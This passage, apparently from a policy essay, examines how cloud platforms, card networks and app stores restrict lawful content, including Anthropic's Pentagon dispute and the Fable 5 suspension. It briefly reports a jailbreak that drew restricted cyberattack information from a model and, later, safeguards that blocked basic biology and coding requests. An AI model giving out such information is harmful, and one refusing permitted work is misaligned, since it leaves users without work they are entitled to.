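Kreimer's theory suggests that a cautious intermediary would drop Claude altogether to avoid antagonizing the Pentagon. Microsoft instead paid lawyers to find the narrowest reading of the designation that kept Claude on sale. But the theory concerns customers whose business isn't worth the legal expense, and Claude brings the cloud providers billions of dollars. All three providers might have removed a small supplier under the same designation from their catalogues within the week.

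The cloud providers complied for defence work. AWS said on 10 March that it was helping customers move Department of War workloads to other models on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*). These customers lost Claude and had to test a replacement, but they kept their cloud provider, so AWS could keep their business whichever side won. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*).

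Courts have disagreed about the government's role. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *supply chain risk*). She permanently blocked the measures before her, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

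On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a separate 2018 law that the Pentagon had also relied on. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

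Katsas was more concerned about control over the model than about contract wording. Even if Anthropic had signed the "any lawful use" clause, it would still have trained the model, and the Pentagon could not have been sure what the next version would refuse. Any company that rents Claude has the same problem, even if it only wants the model to write stabbing scenes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court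 has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

### How a complaint from Amazon took Fable 5 offline

AWS began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got the model to give restricted information about cyberattacks. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to senior officials, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

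Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

Accounts conflict over what warning Anthropic received. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a security threat before then. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Anthropic disputed that there was much to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and repair the faults, and said other companies' models could do the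 same.

It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but products that depended on Fable stopped working for nearly three weeks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's direct customers got Fable back on 1 July, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

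Anthropic brought Fable back with additional safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users complained that Fable now restricted more coding tasks and blocked basic biology questions, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. Amazon's complaint had helped change what the model would do for customers of every cloud platform, but Amazon needed the government to achieve this, and Anthropic designed the new safeguards.

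The episode may lead suppliers to rate the severity of jailbreaks more consistently. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic plans to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale.

### Fake-nude sites that stayed online

In July 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 websites that use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let users sign in with Google.

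These sites cause obvious harm to identifiable people, and the suppliers had grounds to act under their own terms. Amazon responded that it reviews reports of violations and acts quickly to disable prohibited content. Even if it does, most of the sites may stay online, because somebody has to find each one, work out who hosts it and file a report. The suppliers also had less information than a managed model service would have. A company that hosts a website or delivers its pages may never see the model that makes the pictures, which could be an open-weight model on another machine.

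WikiLeaks and Rohrer complained that suppliers restricted too much, while Amnesty's and Indicator's findings suggest that they restrict too little. Both can be right, because suppliers respond to public attention. AWS dropped WikiLeaks when the leaked cables were getting worldwide attention, and Microsoft investigated Unit 8200 after a front-page story. An obscure site that harms a few hundred people gets no such scrutiny unless a journalist reports on it.

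The parties that first raised concerns were quite different from those that made the decisions. The Guardian raised them about Unit 8200, Amazon about Fable, and Latitude, a customer, about the stories in its own AI Dungeon.

### The cases nobody reports

The count of four, three and two covers famous disputes. WikiLeaks, Parler and Anthropic had lawyers, large audiences or both, and Rohrer had enough followers for his complaint to reach newspapers in several countries. The startup that Microsoft turned down as "Unmanaged" left a post on a support forum, but most small companies in that position probably leave no public record.

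Newspapers also favour sudden events. They wouldn't report that a model declines a police analyst's request every morning, even if those refusals affected more work in a year than the Parler suspension did. Nine well-publicised cases can't show whether cloud platforms or developers make most of the decisions that go unreported.

Products that companies decided not to build because of content rules are even harder to count. Suppose the founders of the crime-fiction company first planned to serve romance novelists, but switched to crime writers after reading Anthropic's ban on depicting sexual intercourse. Anthropic would have changed their business without blocking a prompt or sending an email, and the founders might not even consider it a restriction.

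## Payment companies and app stores as precedents

The crime-fiction company also depends on card networks to take payments and, if it sells an iPhone app, on Apple to approve the app. Card networks and app stores were restricting lawful content years before cloud platforms rented out language models, so their record is a rough guide to how a few suppliers use their power over what other businesses can sell.

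### How a card network's rule reaches a shop

Several companies handle a card payment for a game:

1. The shop passes the card details to a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal.
2. The processor sends the transaction to an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which collects card payments for merchants.
3. The acquirer sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.
4. The network asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment.

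Mastercard contracts with banks, so a shop may never deal with Mastercard directly. Mastercard's rules bind the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments, and the acquirer puts them into its contracts with processors and merchants. The shop can then put the same rules into its terms for its suppliers. Pass-through terms on Bedrock work the same way, but with fewer companies in between.

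Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 prohibits transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, in its "sole discretion", decides may damage its brand. The rule, quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, also covers products that are patently offensive and lack "serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour. Acquirers that fail to act on complaints face fines and other penalties.

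An acquirer therefore has to guess what Mastercard would find embarrassing. It has reason to guess strictly, because being too lenient may bring a penalty, while turning away a shop loses only that shop's fees. The hosts Kreimer described had much the same incentive to drop a website. The processor has to guess what the acquirer will tolerate, and the shop has to guess what the processor will tolerate. A vague rule can get stricter at each step, even if nobody at Mastercard has looked at the goods.

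### The campaign against Steam and itch.io

Valve's Steam, the dominant shop for PC games, had sold sex games for years. In April 2025, players, the media and British lawmakers objected to *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. Its developers withdrew it from Steam under this pressure, and itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, banned it. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, counted almost 500 other games on Steam with rape or incest tags. Its supporters emailed Steam's leadership about them without success.

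On 26 May the campaign turned to payment companies. Supporters sent them 1,067 emails without any visible result, according to *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam* by NCOSE, an American anti-pornography organisation that joined the campaign. On 11 July Collective Shout published an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse.

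Four days later, Steam banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or the card networks and banks behind them, in particular "certain kinds of adult only content". Valve told 404 Media (*Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*) that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying its other games. Valve did not answer when the reporter asked where developers could find the standards.

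There is no reliable count of the games Steam removed. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* cites PC Gamer journalist Ted Litchfield, who found 456 removals listed on a site that tracks the store. But the list included most of the offending games twice, along with demos, add-ons and unrelated games, so the true number must be well below 456.

Itch.io went much further, hiding all its adult content from search and browsing on 23 July without warning the creators. Notebookcheck put the number of hidden titles at more than 20,000. People who already owned the games could still download them, though itch.io planned to remove some pages permanently.

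In its *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io gave two reasons for acting more drastically than Steam. The first was that Steam approves every game before selling it, so its owner, Valve, knew roughly what was in the store and could pick out particular titles. Itch.io lets anyone publish, had more than two million pages, and could not trust creators to tag them accurately. The second was that itch.io was a small company with little ability to "push back", and losing PayPal would have left it unable to pay many of its creators.

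The second reason fits Kreimer's prediction that small customers fare worse, but the first might have produced the same result at a much larger company. A company that doesn't know what its users have made can't quickly remove a small part of it. AI Dungeon's maker had a similar problem when OpenAI gave it little time to build a filter.

On 31 July itch.io put free adult content back in its search results. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reports that paid content was to return more slowly while the company looked for other payment processors. If itch.io had objected to the content itself, it would probably have treated free and paid games alike.

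### Who decided?

On 1 August 2025, Mastercard denied in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game platforms. It said it allowed all lawful purchases and required merchants to have controls against unlawful ones.

Valve gave PC Gamer a different account. It said it had asked to speak to Mastercard, but Mastercard dealt only with the processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell any game that was legal to distribute. The processors rejected this policy and "specifically cited" Rule 5.12.7.

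Both accounts could be accurate, because Mastercard does not need to evaluate a game if a bank does so first out of fear. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats damage to its brand as a separate reason to forbid a sale.

The banks and processors had some discretion. Verotel and CCBill, which the International Game Developers Association recommended as less risk-averse processors, accept adult businesses and the major cards. Stripe does not support content designed for sexual gratification, according to Stevivor's *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation*. A blanket ban by the card networks would have stopped all three processors from handling card payments for such content.

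The open letter may also have had less effect than it is credited with. In early July PayPal told Valve that one of its banks would immediately stop processing all Steam transactions in certain currencies, according to heise online's *Why players can no longer pay with PayPal on Steam*. That was probably before the letter came out. PCGamesInsider.biz's *PayPal pulls Steam support for most currencies* lists six currencies that still worked, including dollars, euros and pounds. Customers who paid in any other currency could no longer use PayPal to buy any game on Steam, regardless of its content.

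Valve heard the processors' complaint, defended its policy and received a refusal before it changed its rules, which is a lot to fit into four days. The emails that seemed to have failed may have started the process, or the banks may have had their own concerns.

### Rape games and collateral damage

Caitlin Roper, Collective Shout's campaigns manager, told TweakTown that losing access to rape games on popular platforms was "a minor inconvenience" and did not violate anyone's rights. Her argument has some merit, since players could still buy tens of thousands of other games and a payment company has some claim to choose what it profits from.

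The evidence behind the campaign was weaker. Players, rather than developers, assign tags on Steam, sometimes as a joke. 404 Media asked Collective Shout whether its team had played the tagged games to check their content, and got no answer. A game in which someone recovers from abuse can have the same tag as a game that celebrates it. The crime-fiction company has reason to worry about similar errors, because a search for "murder" would match everything it produces.

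Roper's argument is also stronger for Steam than for itch.io, where the action hid thousands of works that had nothing to do with rape. Boarlord, a developer of adult adventure games, said many trans and queer creators lived on their itch.io earnings or used them to top up their income. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future also argues in *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games* that restrictions on adult content always harm vulnerable groups.

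In September 2026 Valve began requiring Steam users in Australia to prove their age with a credit card before accessing adult content. The country's online safety rules required an age check, but Valve chose a method that shuts out many adults. Plunkett (2026) points out in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults* that millions of Australians have no credit card. According to Parreno (2026), in *Steam Uses Credit Cards For Age Verification In Australia*, PlayStation, Xbox and the Epic Games Store offer easier checks, such as a face scan.

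### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share open-weight image models and the pictures they make with them. Its card processor stopped serving it in May 2025, two months before the Steam removals, even though Civitai had tightened its content rules in April. Civitai told users that the processor objected to it allowing explicit AI-generated images, even legal ones. Civitai had to turn to other payment methods, such as cryptocurrency.

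That July, 404 Media reported that payment processors had forced Civitai and a similar site, Tensor.Art, to remove some adult content. The complaint against Civitai was stronger than the one against itch.io because people had used models from Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. 404 Media treated the creative work on itch.io, by contrast, as collateral damage.

Civitai's users could download the models and run them at home, where no developer or cloud platform could filter the output. But Civitai relied on card payments to cover the cost of its servers, so it still had to satisfy a bank.

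### A sheriff's letter to Visa and Mastercard

American courts dealt with official pressure on card networks in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Backpage was a classified advertising site with an adult section that police associated with prostitution and trafficking. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop letting people use their cards on the site. Both companies did so within days.

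Backpage sued the sheriff, and that November a federal appeals court ordered him to stop threatening the card companies. Judge Richard Posner wrote that an official may criticise a business but may not use legal threats to cut off its income and so silence its advertisers. Visa said it had made its own decision, but the court still ruled against the sheriff.

Backpage's victory was limited because the order bound the sheriff but left the card networks free to keep refusing the site. The sheriff's suspicion also had some basis, since Backpage's chief executive pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to facilitate prostitution.

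The case would also have been of little use to itch.io, because Collective Shout is a private group and the constitutional rule that Dart broke applies only to the government. A cloud customer would have the same problem if a campaign group, rather than an official, persuaded AWS to drop it.

### The fair banking order

On 7 August 2025, three weeks after Steam changed its rules, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14331* (White House, 2025) on what its supporters call debanking, the refusal of financial services to lawful customers. The order is mostly about conservatives and does not mention games. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting a customer's services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the provider dislikes "for political reasons".

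A bank that drops a shop because it finds the shop's sex games embarrassing may not fit that definition, since embarrassment isn't obviously a political reason. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It mainly instructs regulators, who had 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer makes a bank look bad, from the guidance they use to examine banks.

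The OCC (2025), the federal agency that supervises national banks, soon found evidence that reputation mattered to banks. It reviewed the nine largest national banks' policies from 2020 to 2023. Under these policies, some banks refused certain services to adult entertainment businesses or required senior staff to approve them. One bank restricted industries whose activities were "not illegal" but conflicted with its values. These findings were preliminary, came from an agency carrying out the president's order, and do not show how many customers the banks turned away.

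In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that bars them from criticising a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to close an account because of the customer's views or lawful speech. The rule also bars them from using reputation as a reason to press a bank to accept a customer (OCC, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). It took effect on 9 June (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed similar limits on itself in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

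The agencies argued that supervising reputation did not make banks safer. The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for their overall condition. If the agencies were right, regulators had little reason to push banks into dropping embarrassing customers. But a bank may still want to avoid a scandal, because it can lose business without coming close to failure.

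The rule leaves banks free to do that, because it "only constrains agency action". One commenter had warned the agencies about an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor gets a bank to drop somebody else. The rule does not stop a bank from giving in to that pressure, or Mastercard from enforcing Rule 5.12.7.

Other agencies have addressed payment companies directly. In March 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, warned Visa not to deny people service over their political or religious views, or to let its member banks do so unlawfully. It sent PayPal a similar letter saying that cutting off customers in a way "inconsistent with your terms of service" could break the law. This threat is weaker against a company whose terms reserve sole discretion, as Mastercard's rule does. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against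 debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the limits of its authority could hinder this effort.

In Britain, banks and other payment providers must normally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before ending a service under a contract made since 28 April 2026. EU law gives residents a right to a basic bank account, but only as consumers, so it would not help a games shop. Of all these measures, the British rule comes closest to the protection that suspended cloud customers lack. Itch.io's creators got no notice, although it was the marketplace, not a bank, that acted against them.

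### How app stores review apps

Card networks mostly respond to complaints after a sale, whereas Apple uses automated tools and human reviewers to check every app and update before it appears in the App Store. Its guidelines forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Apps that show users' posts must also have ways to filter objectionable material, report it, and block abusive users. Apple therefore makes developers do most of the moderation.

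Developers answer a questionnaire about violence, sex and other sensitive content, and their answers determine the app's age rating. Google also reviews apps for its Play store and uses a questionnaire to rate them. Labels can also cause disputes. GamesRadar+'s *Steam is a monopoly with very few precedents* quotes a developer whose game Valve had marked as adults-only without explanation, and who felt "completely at their whim".

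If Apple rejects an app, the developer can fix the problem, argue with the reviewer or appeal to a review board. Developers can also appeal after Apple removes an app that was already on sale. Apple's transparency report for 2022 gives these totals:

| Apple's App Store, 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 6,101,913 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,679,694 |
| Apps removed from the store | 186,195 |
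| Appeals against removal | 18,412 |
| Apps restored after an appeal | 616 |

Apple rejected about 28 per cent of submissions. Developers appealed against roughly one removal in ten, and about 3 per cent of those appeals succeeded. The low success rate could mean that Apple makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. The totals also include fraud, spam and broken software, so they are weak evidence of how Apple treats controversial speech.

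Google has reported that in 2024 it kept 2.36 million apps that broke its policies out of the Play store and banned more than 158,000 developer accounts. Without the number of submissions or the results of appeals, nobody can work out how strict that is. Still, both companies publish more about app removals than AWS, Google Cloud or Anthropic publishes about suspended AI customers on its enforcement pages.

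### Tumblr, Parler and Grok

In November 2018 Apple removed the app of Tumblr, a blogging service known for its adult communities, from its App Store after child sexual abuse material was found on the service. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, and its app returned to the store before the ban began on 17 December. Tumblr's image classifier then flagged many harmless pictures.

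Tumblr had to remove the abuse material, but its ban also covered a great deal of lawful content. Apple did not publicly demand the wider ban, and Verizon, which owned Tumblr at the time, may have wanted a site that advertisers would like. In 2022 Matt Mullenweg, whose company had since bought Tumblr, said he would not bring pornography back, citing the card companies and the app stores, Apple's in particular. A company that needs both has to follow whichever rules are stricter.

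Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January 2021, two days after the Capitol riot. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a moderation plan and removed the app on 9 January. AWS also stopped hosting Parler that month. Parler returned to the iPhone in May. To comply with Apple's rules, its iPhone app hid posts that Parler had labelled as hateful, but people could still see them on its website.

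Five years later, both stores were much slower to act against two of Elon Musk's apps, X and Grok. Around the start of January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, many of which appeared on X. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until the problem was fixed. Campaign groups made the same request.

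Apple and Google left both X and Grok in their stores. X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Apple and Google may have privately pressed for these changes. But Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so Musk's companies had other reasons to act.

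Parler had far fewer users than X, and Musk had the money and political connections to make removing X risky. That again fits the prediction that small customers fare worse, but the cases also differ in other ways. Parler was accused of tolerating its users' threats, while X could fix much of its problem by changing one feature.

### What Europe's rules changed

Apple's App Store used to be the only app store for iPhones. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple is a gatekeeper, a company that controls an important gateway between businesses and users. Since March 2024 it has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks apps for these stores, mainly for malware and other security problems, but it can't apply its full content rules to them.

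In February 2025 a rival store, AltStore PAL, began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. Apple objected publicly and said it would never allow Hot Tub in its own store. Apple still controlled the device, but under the law it no longer controlled what content people could get on it, at least if they were willing to install another store. Most app developers will probably still follow Apple's rules, because most of their customers use Apple's store.

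### Payments, app stores and cloud AI compared

| | Card payments | App stores | Cloud AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Two dominant networks in most Western countries, with many banks and processors | Two main stores, but often only one per phone | Three big cloud platforms, several leading model developers and many smaller hosts |
| What the intermediary can see | The shop, its type of business and the amount, but usually not the item | The app before publication, but little of what people later do in it | Every prompt and answer on a managed model service |
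| How finely it can act | A category of goods, a currency or a whole shop | One app, sometimes in one country, or a developer's whole account | One answer, one model or a customer's whole account |
| Published rules | Long rulebooks with broad discretion; banks may keep their own policies private | Detailed guidelines | Usage policies and filter definitions, often with vague terms |
| Appeal | The shop has to go through its processor or bank | A formal process, with some published results | Customer support or an account team, with no promised appeal on the main enforcement pages |
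| Ease of leaving | Hard, because other processors mostly use the same networks | Hard on an iPhone, except through a website or in places with rival stores | Often a few weeks' work for a small company |

The clearest similarity is that a company with its own business to protect may interpret another company's vague terms, such as Mastercard's "serious artistic value" or Anthropic's "glorify". Valve stopped selling some games to protect sales of all the others, and AWS might rather lose a small publisher than argue with Anthropic over a stabbing scene.

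The comparison is less helpful for explaining how suppliers enforce their rules. A cloud platform's content filter can block one sentence and allow the next, and customers can usually loosen it or switch it off. A card network cannot remove a paragraph from a novel, and a shop cannot adjust the network's definition of offensive content. A cloud platform therefore has less need to threaten a company's whole income to get rid of a small amount of content.

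Fine-grained control can also hide restrictions. More than 20,000 games disappeared from itch.io's search results at once, which led to petitions, news coverage and a public denial from Mastercard. If a filter had blocked the same amount of writing a few sentences at a time, each writer might have assumed that the software was broken. Card networks also rely heavily on complaints, so their enforcement depends on who campaigns hardest. A platform that scans every prompt can treat obscure and famous customers more alike, but only if it reviews their cases with equal care.

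Companies can avoid an AI provider's rules by running their own model, but they have no similar way to replace a card network such as Visa. If the crime-fiction company wanted to add sex scenes to its chatbot, it could download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server, where Anthropic's ban wouldn't apply. Apple could still reject the iPhone app, and Stripe could still refuse the payments. The company could sell the scenes on its own website through a specialist payment processor such as CCBill, probably at a higher fee, but Mastercard's rule would still apply.

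## What the law requires of cloud platforms

If AWS suspended the crime-fiction company over its stabbing scenes, the company would probably have its strongest rights in the EU, where a hosting provider must give reasons when it cuts off a customer over content. But that law fits hosting a website much better than renting out a model. American law mostly protects AWS. Competition law could make it cheaper to leave AWS, but a competition regulator would have no reason to consider whether the scenes glorified violence.

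### Terms and reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers intermediaries, companies that transmit or store information for other people, and puts the most duties on those that show the information to the public.

| What a customer can demand | Who owes it | Does an ordinary cloud host owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms, enforced proportionately (Article 14) | Every intermediary | Yes |
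| A statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Yes |
| A free internal complaint procedure (Article 20) | Online platforms, except small ones | Usually not |
| Access to an independent dispute body (Article 21) | Online platforms, except small ones | Usually not |
| The right to complain to a national regulator (Article 53) | Applies to every intermediary | Yes |

Under Article 14, an intermediary must set out any restrictions on customers' content in clear and unambiguous language. It must also describe how it moderates content, including what it leaves to algorithms and what people review. It must enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to customers' freedom of expression.

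The DSA defines terms and conditions as all the clauses that govern the relationship between the intermediary and its customers, whatever they are called. Anthropic's usage policy probably counts as part of AWS's terms if AWS's contract incorporates it. In that case, AWS could not excuse an overly strict reading of "glorify" by pointing out that Anthropic wrote the word. But Article 14 mainly concerns how a company explains and enforces its rules, and it does not list lawful content that a company must accept, so AWS could probably ban murder stories if it announced the change clearly.

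Article 17 of the DSA applies when a host removes a customer's information, or suspends the service or the account, because it considers that information illegal or contrary to its terms. The host must explain the decision by the time it takes effect. It must state the facts and the law or contract clause it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the customer can challenge the decision. AWS does not promise reasons on its abuse detection page, but European customers may be entitled to them under the DSA.

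Customers can enforce this right in court. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić after X made his account harder to find without telling him. The court did so partly because X had not properly explained its decision. However, Article 17 doesn't require platforms to warn customers before suspending them, and it covers only decisions based on content. AWS's rules allow it to suspend a customer for ignoring an email. If it suspended the crime-fiction company for that reason, the company might have no right to a statement of reasons.

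The appeal procedures apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that spread customers' information to the public as more than a minor feature. The DSA's recitals (its explanatory introduction) exclude cloud services that only provide the infrastructure behind someone else's website or app. A social network must therefore offer a free review to a user whose post it removes, but AWS generally doesn't have to offer one to a company whose entire business it removes from its servers.

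### Is a managed model service a host?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Its recitals give cloud computing as an example, so AWS is clearly a host when it stores the crime-fiction company's website. It is less clear whether AWS is also a host when it provides Bedrock.

The company provides the prompt, but Bedrock may discard it as soon as the model has answered. AWS keeps prompts sent to the Fable models for up to 30 days, but for safety checks, not because customers asked for storage. The answer fits the definition even less well, since the model wrote it. Article 17 therefore probably doesn't cover a content filter that blocks a stabbing scene before it reaches the novelist.

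The company has a better argument about material it deliberately keeps on the service, such as saved instructions or a customised model. Its argument would be strongest if AWS suspended the company's whole account, which would take down the website too. Even then, AWS could reply that it objected to text the model had written, and that the company had not provided any forbidden information.

A broader reading is possible. The DSA's recitals mention cloud computing without separating storage from processing, and a customer who loses either one has the same need for reasons. But the DSA took its categories from a 2000 directive that protected hosts from liability for other people's files, and a company whose own machines write the text is in a rather different position. The narrower reading seems stronger for single prompts and answers, and the broader one for saved material.

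Cloud platforms may not want to argue that they aren't hosts, even if it would spare them from having to give reasons. Hosts are exempt from liability for illegal information they store if they don't know about it, or if they remove it quickly once they do. A platform that denied being a host would weaken its claim to that exemption.

The novelist has no contract with AWS, so she has no claim against it under Article 17. But if the crime-fiction company saves her drafts, it is probably a host itself and would have to give her reasons if it deleted them for breaking its rules. The exemptions for small companies don't cover this duty, so even a three-person company could owe her an explanation, although AWS doesn't owe the company one.

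### What model developers must tell their customers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its licence, and the applicable acceptable use policies, and must explain its capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to understand them.

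The right to see the usage policy adds little, because Anthropic already publishes its own. The duty to explain limitations might be more useful. Before building anything, a crime-fiction company would want to know if a model tends to refuse to write stabbing scenes, and a refusal is arguably a limitation. But the Act doesn't mention refusals, and the model's developer might try to comply by saying only that the model declines some harmful requests.

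Builders can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to answering builders' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

A platform that only hosts another company's model does not have to provide these documents. A platform that alters the model might have to, but the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if the changes used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Microsoft probably used far less than that when it changed DeepSeek R1 before selling it on Azure. The AI Act therefore does little to help customers find out what a cloud platform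 has done to a model.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Even without documentation, their customers can download the model and test it.

### Why American law favours the platform

The First Amendment bars American governments from abridging freedom of speech, but it doesn't bind private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against television producers who had sued a private non-profit under the First Amendment, even though New York City had chosen the non-profit to run Manhattan's public-access channels. An AWS customer who made the same claim would have a weaker case, because no government chose AWS to rent out models.

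Congress might also have trouble forcing platforms to allow more content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices treated a social network's choices about which posts to show in its feed as the network's own protected expression. The case didn't settle whether the same protection covers a filter on a rented model, which may be less expressive than a news feed. If courts extend the reasoning to such filters, AWS could use the First Amendment to challenge a law requiring it to allow the stabbing scene.

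Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, widely known for protecting websites from liability for their users' posts, also gives platforms a defence when they block material. Under subsection (c)(2), a provider is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, "excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The test is whether the provider considers a scene too violent, so a jury couldn't decide the case by finding the scene tame.

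A second part of the same subsection protects companies that give others the technical means to block material, and a content filter fits that description fairly well. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court held that this provision protected Kaspersky, a security company whose software had blocked Zango's programs.

The protection has limits. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same appeals court held that a company can't call a rival's product objectionable merely to hurt competition. If Amazon sold its own tool for crime writers and blocked only competing ones, the crime-fiction company might have a claim. A customer could also sue over a broken promise, but cloud contracts contain few promises about content and give the platform wide power to suspend service. Parler had a contract with AWS, but the court refused to order AWS to restore its service while the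 case went on.

### When an official makes the complaint

A customer has a better chance if a government official pressured the platform. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. It distinguished criticism from threats much as the appeals court had in the case of the sheriff who wrote to Visa and Mastercard.

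To tell persuasion from coercion, the Supreme Court looked at the official's tone, whether the official had power over the intermediary, whether the intermediary understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Senator Lieberman's public call for companies to drop WikiLeaks would probably count as persuasion, since he couldn't fine Amazon himself. A letter from an agency that was investigating Amazon would look much more like coercion.

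*Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided a month later, shows how hard such a claim can be to bring. Social media users sued over restrictions on their posts, which they blamed on pressure from Biden administration officials. The Court ruled that they had no standing to seek an injunction, largely because they hadn't linked particular restrictions to the officials, and the networks had their own reasons to moderate. A cloud customer who gets no explanation for a platform's decision will rarely know that an official was involved, let alone be able to prove it.

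Even the NRA gained little from its victory. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted in 2018. The precedent should still deter other officials, who can no longer make the same argument.

### Rules that come with a government contract

The American government can influence models more easily as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. To keep a model neutral, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

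Contracts must require the seller to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the seller broke these principles and failed to fix the problem. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that, to carry out the order, they should obtain the acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Federal agencies can therefore use contracts to get some of what the AI Act gives European builders by law.

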